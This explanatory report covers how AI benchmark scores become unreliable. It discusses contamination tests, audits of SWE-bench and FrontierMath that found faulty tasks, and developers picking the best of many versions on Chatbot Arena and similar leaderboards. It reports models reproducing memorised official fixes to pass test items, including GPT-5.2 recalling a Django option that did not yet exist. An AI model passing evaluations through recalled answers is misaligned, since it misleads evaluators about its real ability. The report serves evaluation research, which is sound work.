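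p = (number of shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffled copies, and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The published order ranks third out of 100, and for a model not trained on the file, it would rank third or higher only 3% of the time. A tester who flags every model with p at or below 0.05 will therefore flag a clean model at most 5% of the time.

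With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, and reaching a p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoided this by cutting the file into about 50 blocks. Within each block, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

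They tried it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, with p-values of about 2 in 100 billion or less, but missed all three that appeared once. In a follow-up experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

The guarantee depends on the order of the questions having no meaning. If a file groups similar questions together or numbers them, any model may assign a higher probability to the published order, even if it never saw the file. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test had flagged them for models that could not have seen them. The method also detects only copies in the original order, so it would miss a reworded or reshuffled copy.

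Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in the public models of 2023. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) then applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every open model examined except one. Developers have long since replaced those models, so both results are mainly of historical interest.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A tester can also show a model the beginning of a question and see whether it writes the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, and it answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the whole question. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, completed only 3.8% of the problems.

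Some endings are easy to guess, so the method needs a control. Wu and colleagues used LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, and Qwen completed none of them. When they supplied 80% of each problem instead, both models completed 5% of the problems, presumably because little was left to guess.

Several teams had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with freshly generated arithmetic problems, and random rewards no longer reliably improved scores. They concluded that the earlier training had mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

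This method needs no token probabilities, so it works on any model that a tester can prompt, but it detects only memorisation strong enough to show up in the output. When Shi and colleagues tried a version of it on texts known to be in OLMo 2's training data, its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A long exact completion is strong evidence of contamination, but a model's failure to produce one does little to rule it out.

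### Writing a twin of the test

A tester can also check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They built GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 problems written by people without any help from a language model.

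The comparison depends on how closely the new problems match the old ones. Zhang and colleagues asked writers for problems with the same mix of solution steps as GSM8K, and discarded any whose answer a second person could not reproduce. They then selected problems so that the answers in both sets were similar in size. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.4 on the new set and 4.1 on the old one, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

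Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Small gaps mean little, because chance alone can produce a 3-point difference when each set has about 1,200 to 1,300 questions and scores are around 80%.

A drop in score does not show what caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, as a proxy for having seen them, and found that it had a correlation of only 0.36 with the drop. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the questions fairly low probability. The team suspected that its developers had trained it with a scoring model that had learned GSM8K solutions. Llemma, an open mathematics model, showed almost no drop even though its training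 data contained a few GSM8K problems.

The absence of a drop does not show that the training data was clean, either. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has also seen the answers. The twin still showed that the model's GSM8K score was a fair guide to new problems of the same kind. It could not rule out shallow generalisation, since a twin copies the style of the original.

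Twin test sets are expensive to write, and models can train on them once they are published. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k, their twin of GSM8K, private but promised to publish it by June 2025. Leading models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in 2024, so grade-school arithmetic can no longer distinguish between them.

When a benchmark adds questions regularly, testers can check for memorisation without writing a matching set themselves, by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, dates its problems so that testers can do this. AIME, the mathematics competition, provides a new set every year. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B filled in the rest for 6 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

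A drop in scores on newer questions is harder to interpret, because the new questions may be more difficult. Small sets also add a lot of noise. If a model solves about half the problems in each of two 30-question sets, a gap of 25 percentage points could arise by chance. The tester also needs to know the model's training cutoff, and developers may have used newer material in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

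### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a detector catches 40% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the auditor initially puts the probability that a model is contaminated at 50%. If the detector flags the model, that probability rises to 89% (0.20/0.225), so a positive result is fairly strong evidence. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 39% (0.30/0.775), which should hardly change the auditor's mind.

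How well a detector works also depends on how the questions entered the training data. The question-order test misses questions that appear only once or are paraphrased. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that later training can weaken the traces most detectors rely on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that these methods can detect only past contamination, so a clean result for one version of a model doesn't cover the next.

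Running several detection methods helps only if they fail for different reasons, and many rely on the same token probabilities. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is still the best basis for claiming that a benchmark score is uncontaminated, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The strongest evidence of contamination in a major benchmark came from asking models for the answers. It emerged alongside the discovery that many of the benchmark's questions were faulty.

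SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood at the time. The model has to write a change to the code, called a patch. Automated tests, which the model never sees, then check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The tests for the solution came with the human programmers' original fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed sound. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability in model announcements.

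By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% (about 49 tasks), the tests insisted on details that the task description did not call for. One test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
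- In 18.8% (about 26 tasks), the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three.
- The remaining 5.1% (about 7 tasks) had other faults.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI had chosen because they were hard. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. If nobody could pass those 82 except by luck or memory, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The top score was already close to that, at 80.9%.

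This ceiling is approximate. A model may still be able to pass some of the faulty tasks, which would raise the ceiling. The other 362 tasks may also contain faults. The audit examined tasks that a model kept failing, so it would tend to miss tests lenient enough to accept a wrong solution.

A faulty test also gives an advantage to a model that has memorised the original fix. One task, from the web framework Django, is to add a way to stop certain forms from creating new records. The tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. A good programmer who built the same feature but called the option `allow_new` would fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and in its written reasoning it recalled that an `edit_only` parameter was added to Django around version 4.1, the version still under development in the code it was working on. A programmer doing the job at the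 time could not have known this, because the option did not exist yet.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the top score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 solutions involved memorisation.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI set GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the solutions in front of it and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model remembered, while another model graded the replies. All three could reproduce material from some tasks:

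- Given a fragment of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced the essential lines of the official fix, including the exact condition that it added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash had only a task's identification number to go on, and reproduced both details of the description and the corrected line of code.

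The questioner knew the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the solutions, but they do not show how many. OpenAI gave no rate for any model, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Outsiders therefore cannot rescore models on only the tasks OpenAI judged sound, or check its verdicts on the rest.

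### SWE-Bench Pro and the missing quarter

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and when OpenAI questioned models about them, it found fewer signs of memorisation, and no model could recite a complete official fix. The top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.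 The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so the true share could be higher.

Some of these faults can raise scores. Some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The other faults were tests that were too strict and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements the tests enforced. These tend to make correct solutions fail, and they were the main fault in about 25% of the benchmark (34.1% minus 9.4%), or roughly 180 tasks.

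If no model could pass those 180 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but only about 551 lie outside the 180. It must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks that supposedly reject correct answers. Using the agents' lower count, the minimum is about 26.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model may have remembered the original fix, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Ganhotra notes that in April 2026 OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to its own SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 reported signs of it in some problems.
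- It may have guessed well. Programmers follow conventions, and a model that has read a project's code can often predict what its authors would call a new function.
- The fault may not have been fatal. A test that rejects some correct solutions can still accept others, and the reviewers rated faults by severity instead of treating them all as disqualifying.

OpenAI does not decide whether a model guessed the project's conventions or recalled the old fix, and its published figures are not enough to tell. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the score, because guessing conventions correctly is a skill that programmers value, while recalling an old fix does not help with a new bug.

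### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Question sets that are kept private can also be faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI, and has kept almost entirely private. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which scoring software compares with the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

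After human review, the share of problems found to have errors rose to 42%. On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If all of those errors had caused the scoring software to reject the right answer, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the original set.

Keeping the problems private protected them from web crawlers, but it also meant that most of the people who might have spotted a mistake never saw them. Checking even one problem can take a specialist hours or days. Epoch and OpenAI both used AI models to find faults in their benchmarks, and OpenAI says this kind of inspection was too expensive to do at scale until recently.

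Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised every model's scores but left the ranking similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, came first with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier. The old scores were therefore a roughly accurate guide to which model was best at mathematics, but they understated how much mathematics all the models could do.

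## Choosing the best of many versions for a leaderboard

A developer can raise its published score without seeing any of the test questions by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. This is a form of selective disclosure, which also includes running many tests on one model and publishing only the favourable results. Developers have many versions to choose from, because every change to the training data or settings produces a slightly different model.

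### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model. Each version's score is its true score plus a random error, which depends on which questions came up and, in some tests, on who judged the answers. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, any one version has about a 16% chance of scoring at least σ above its true score. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 82%. The developer then publishes only the highest score and leaves out the lower ones that would have balanced it.

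Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, prove that this happens whatever the shape of the errors. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is x or lower. The probability that all N scores are x or lower is F(x)^N, if the errors are independent. On average, the best of N scores exceeds a single score by

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

Picking the highest score gives an expected gain over the mean whenever there are at least two versions and their scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is 0.56σ for 2 versions, 1.54σ for 10, and 2.0σ for 27. Further versions add little, and 50 raise it only to 2.25σ.

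The same thing can happen with a safety score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an assistant on 500 harmful requests each, and every version has a true refusal rate of 95%. The standard error of each score is about 1 percentage point, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best score should be nearly 97%. The failure rate would appear to have dropped by about a third, from 5% to just over 3%, although all 20 versions are equally safe.

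Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, compares choosing the best of many versions to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and reporting only the best run. Developers can also choose among harnesses, the software used to run a model on a benchmark. Reiter reports that an outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, got a much lower score for OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI had reported, and attributes the gap to OpenAI's choice of set-up. In Reiter's view, that choice may have been defensible, but it made comparison with other systems meaningless.

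### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-documented dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that university researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. By early 2025 the site had collected about 3 million votes, and its leaderboard had become one of the most closely watched in the industry.

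A model's share of wins would be an unfair measure, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also has uses in sport and online gaming. It gives each AI model a strength β, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them into ratings with R = 1000 + (400/ln 10)β. In terms of ratings, the probability is

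P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of its battles against the lower-rated model.

Singh and colleagues also work out how noisy the ratings are. After n battles against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of β is 2/√n, or about 347/√n rating points. This standard error in rating points, σ, is about 11 after 1,000 battles and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows how far the highest-rated of several equally good versions should exceed its true rating.

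| Versions tested | Excess in σ | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

For example, if a developer tests 27 versions that all have a true rating of 1200, and each gets 3,000 votes, the highest measured rating should be about 1213. A 13-point lead over another model predicts a win rate of only 52% against it. Users would hardly notice the difference, but that lead can move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

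Chatbot Arena's users write new questions every day, so it is not a static benchmark, and it is hard for developers to memorise the questions in advance. But each version's score still depends on a sample of votes. A developer can test many versions and publish only the one with the luckiest sample.

### The audit of Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of 243 models from 42 developers, based on 2 million battles. They reported that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions on the site and did not have to publish all the results.

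The unreleased models appeared on the site under code names such as "goose" and "flywheel". To find out who owned them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so their questions didn't affect the ratings. The researchers attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

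A model's answer about who made it is sometimes wrong, so some of these attributions may be wrong too. The count also doesn't show how Meta used the results. The researchers never saw the private models' scores, and the 27 may not all have been candidates for the same release.

The paper estimated how much private testing could help by simulating versions with an average rating of 1200. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but its main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20. The gain depends heavily on how much the versions' ratings vary. A 50-point gain from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from 10 implies about 65.

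They also ran two small experiments on the live site:

- They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.
- They submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

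The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be noise, and a gap that size is unsurprising when each rating has a margin of error of about 20 points. Even so, a developer who published only the better result would have gained four places. The 38-point gap between the different versions probably reflects both luck and a real difference. It makes the simulated 50 points look more realistic than the 100, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

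### Training on the visitors' questions

Private testing also gives developers data. The site sends visitors' questions to the developer's servers, so a company with more models on the site receives more questions. The audit estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%.

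Old questions are useful because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close matches are included.

To see what a developer could gain from this data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with the 30% mix and 49.9% with the 70% mix. Scores on MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

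The extra training more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style questions without improving the model's academic knowledge. This resembles the shallow generalisation found in the MuSR experiments. Some of the gain may still be valuable, because a model that has learned to answer the way visitors like could be more pleasant to use, and MMLU would not measure that.

Singh and colleagues had an interest in the leaderboard, because eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere's models compete on it. They disclose this and say they began investigating after noticing that one of their own models appeared in unusually few battles. Their interest is a reason to check their interpretations carefully, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic showing that picking the best of many versions tends to inflate a score.

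### The operators' reply

The site's operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of the audit. Their *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would raise the best rating by only about 11 points. That is close to the 14 points in the table above. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses √(2 ln N), an upper bound on the average excess.

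LMArena added that the excess shrinks as visitors keep voting after release, because the new votes played no part in the developer's choice of version. If the site pools old and new votes, 3,000 new votes would halve the excess from the first 3,000.

The most important objection, made in the unsigned technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation combined luck with real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best version.

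Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use in one of their examples. With 3,000 votes each, random error has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 21 (√(20² + 6.3²)). The top-rated version should then score about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, and only about 4 are luck, which more votes would remove.

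Luck is therefore a small part of the problem once a model has thousands of votes, as the operators say. But the other 38 points can still mislead people who use the leaderboard to compare companies. If two companies are equally capable, the one that tries 27 versions and publishes the best will usually rank above the one that enters a single version. Picking the top-scoring version also favours whatever Arena's voters reward, which may be a friendly tone or attractive formatting rather than accuracy.

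The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said that any developer could test private versions, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It had disclosed private testing in a policy on unreleased models published in March 2024. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

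LMArena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, is not the same as the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results had a 98.6% correlation with the site's rankings. But that correlation came from models in general and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but not how many rating points a developer would gain on the site.

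The operators have since changed some of their rules. They first planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a broader rule from 18 September. If the site tested a model anonymously before release, it now labels the model's rating "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in.

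Under Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, developers may still test several versions privately, see the results privately and withdraw versions. The label addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck, because fresh votes correct for it. But it doesn't show how many versions a company tried, and readers need that number to judge the rest of the gain. Singh and colleagues had asked for every result to be published, a kind of rule that a later section examines.

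### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that Meta had described the ranked model as "optimized for conversationality" and called the results "fake". The ranked version's replies were frivolous and used many emojis, while Lambert found the released version quite smart, with a reasonable tone.

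Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site didn't specifically forbid customised models. But Meta didn't tell readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles, promised to update their policy, and added the released version to the site. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

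An anonymous post circulating at the same time, apparently from a Meta employee, made the more serious accusation that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test questions into the training data. Nobody verified the post. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early problems at the services running the models. His denial didn't address Meta's use of a different version for the leaderboard.

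In a Financial Times interview published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by switching models from one test to another (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

LeCun was a senior figure at Meta but may not have witnessed what he described. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that he had recently claimed almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. Still, his account fits what is publicly known about the Arena entry. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can use different versions for different tests without training any of them on the questions.

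Suppose version A of a model scores 80% on a test of conversation and 60% on a test of programming, while version B scores 70% and 75%. A developer who publishes 80% and 75% is reporting two accurate scores, but neither version achieved both. If the tests measured safety and usefulness, the same practice could make a company appear to have solved a trade-off that still exists in each of its models. This breaks the fourth step in the chain from a safety score to a safety claim, which requires the model tested to be the model deployed.

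### What theory predicts about reusing a test

A related problem with static benchmarks is that developers can test their models on the same questions as often as they like. If they only use the scores to choose among versions they have already built, this inflates the winning score only slightly. On a test of 10,000 questions with scores around 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so even the best of a million equally good versions would on average score only about 2 points above its true score.

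Scores can become much more inflated when developers use earlier scores to design the next version than when they only pick the best of many versions. Suppose a website accepts answers to a yes-or-no test of 1,000 questions and reports each score. Someone fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all. They reverse every answer on each sheet that scores below 50%, which raises its score above 50%, then combine the 400 sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet should score about 69%, even though the person hasn't read any of the questions and would get about 50% on a new test. Choosing the best of the 400 original sheets would have given only about 55%.

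Each score gives a little information about the answer key, and a submitter can learn more by combining many scores. With k submissions and n questions, the error from choosing among fixed versions grows roughly as √(ln k/n), while the error from combining earlier results can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed this kind of attack in *The Ladder* and proposed a leaderboard that resists it. Their leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone submitting random answers would see the same number almost every time and learn very little.

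Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more general defence in *The Reusable Holdout*. Their software compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports the training result, which gives the developer no new information about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. In one simulation with random labels, where no method could truly do better than 50%, ordinary reuse of the held-out data produced an apparent accuracy of over 60%. The protected version reported about 50%.

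Both defences work by limiting what developers learn from the test. They would not protect a site that gives developers its visitors' questions and conversations, as Arena does when it tests unreleased models.

### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

By 2019 researchers had been reusing the ImageNet test set for years without such protections, so the theory gave reason to expect serious damage. Recht and colleagues checked that year by building a new ImageNet test. Scores fell, but the models stayed in largely the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

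That is evidence against heavy over-tuning. If researchers had mainly been learning the quirks of the old pictures, the newer models should have improved less on the new pictures. The researchers seem to have made real progress on image recognition.

A ranking stays correct when the models' scores are inflated by similar amounts, or when the gaps between them are larger than the differences in inflation. If selection adds 13 more points to model A's rating than to model B's, A is still the better model when it leads by 30 points, but B is better when A leads by only 10.

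For language models, the ImageNet result is most reassuring when no developer has trained on the test questions, all have prepared for the test to a similar extent, and the differences in score are large. Some evidence so far fits this. For example, the FrontierMath ranking changed little after the corrections.

The reassurance is weaker when developers have prepared differently for the test. GSM8K scores overstated the ability of Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's, and MMLU scores overstated the ability of newer models relative to older ones. Close rankings are also unreliable. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were ranked with four other models between them. Meta entered a different Llama 4 model on the leaderboard from the one it released, so the entry could not have been a fair guide to the released model, however good the test was.

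Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose two assistants refuse 99% and 97% of the harmful requests in a familiar test, and both rates fall by 12 percentage points in a new one. The first assistant is still the safer of the two, but it complies with 13 of every 100 harmful requests in the new test, compared with 1 in the familiar one.

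## Why developers publish flattering scores

Developers decide which of their scores to publish, and high scores help them sell. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. According to Eriksson and colleagues, companies also use benchmarks to attract investors and to show that they are ahead of competitors.

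Reporters cover a new model on the day of its release, when few outsiders have tried it. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) relied on test results that Meta had published. High scores probably help with recruiting too, and they appeal to national pride. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued that the model was ahead of current Chinese ones (*Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, TechRepublic, 2026).

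A misleading score mostly harms people other than the developer who published it. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team around a model because it scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, unaware that the model may have memorised some of the answers. The director's company loses time and money, but the developer has already made the sale. A misleading safety score can also harm people who never bought or used the model.

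### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B have equally good models and compete for 10 units of business. If their scores are equal, they get 5 units each. If one scores higher, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Either can raise its score by optimising for the test, which takes 1 unit of effort. The table shows what A and B end up with, in that order.

| | B does not optimise | B optimises |
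|---|---|---|
| A does not optimise | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| A optimises | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

A does better by optimising, whether or not B does. If B doesn't optimise, A gets 7 units instead of 5, and if B does, A gets 4 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both optimise and get 4 units each, though they would have got 5 each if neither had.

Readers lose too, because they don't know how much each developer has inflated its score. Suppose true scores and inflation vary independently between models, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The higher-scoring of two models is then the better one only 75% of the time, whereas without inflation or sampling error it always would be. (The probability is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ, the correlation between the gap in scores and the gap in ability, is √(9/(9 + 9)) = 0.71.)

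The outcome changes if readers can catch an inflated score and punish it. A developer gains 2 units by optimising here, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. That means the penalty itself has to exceed 4 units if the chance of being caught is 50%, or 20 units, twice the size of the whole market, if the chance is 10%.

### The choices behind a launch table

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced models in the first week of September 2026. Each published a score on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. The top three scores are within two tasks of one another. Marie compared the companies' tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) and warned that these scores did not come from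 one controlled experiment.

A developer first chooses which benchmarks to show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the 67.4% on DeepSWE in the body but leaves that benchmark out of the summary table. The table opens with SWE-bench Pro, where Fable 5.1 beats OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 81.2% to 64.6%. OpenAI had judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken, and its *GPT-6 Astra* omits the benchmark from its table. Both companies can defend these choices, which favor their own models.

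The tables also include losses, however. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beats the new model in six of the nine rows that compare them.

The version of a benchmark can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Meta used version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, while the other three companies used version 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 5 by about 2 points on version 2.1 but trails it by about 15 on version 4.0.

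Companies also test the same model under different conditions. The table shows the percentage scores three companies published for two older models on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and AutomationBench, which tests office tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
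| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld, which is higher than Opus 5's score in OpenAI's table but lower than the 75.4% Anthropic reports for Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used a subset of tasks that need no internet access, and that it took Opus 5's score from the official leaderboard because Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. Marie found that Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement.

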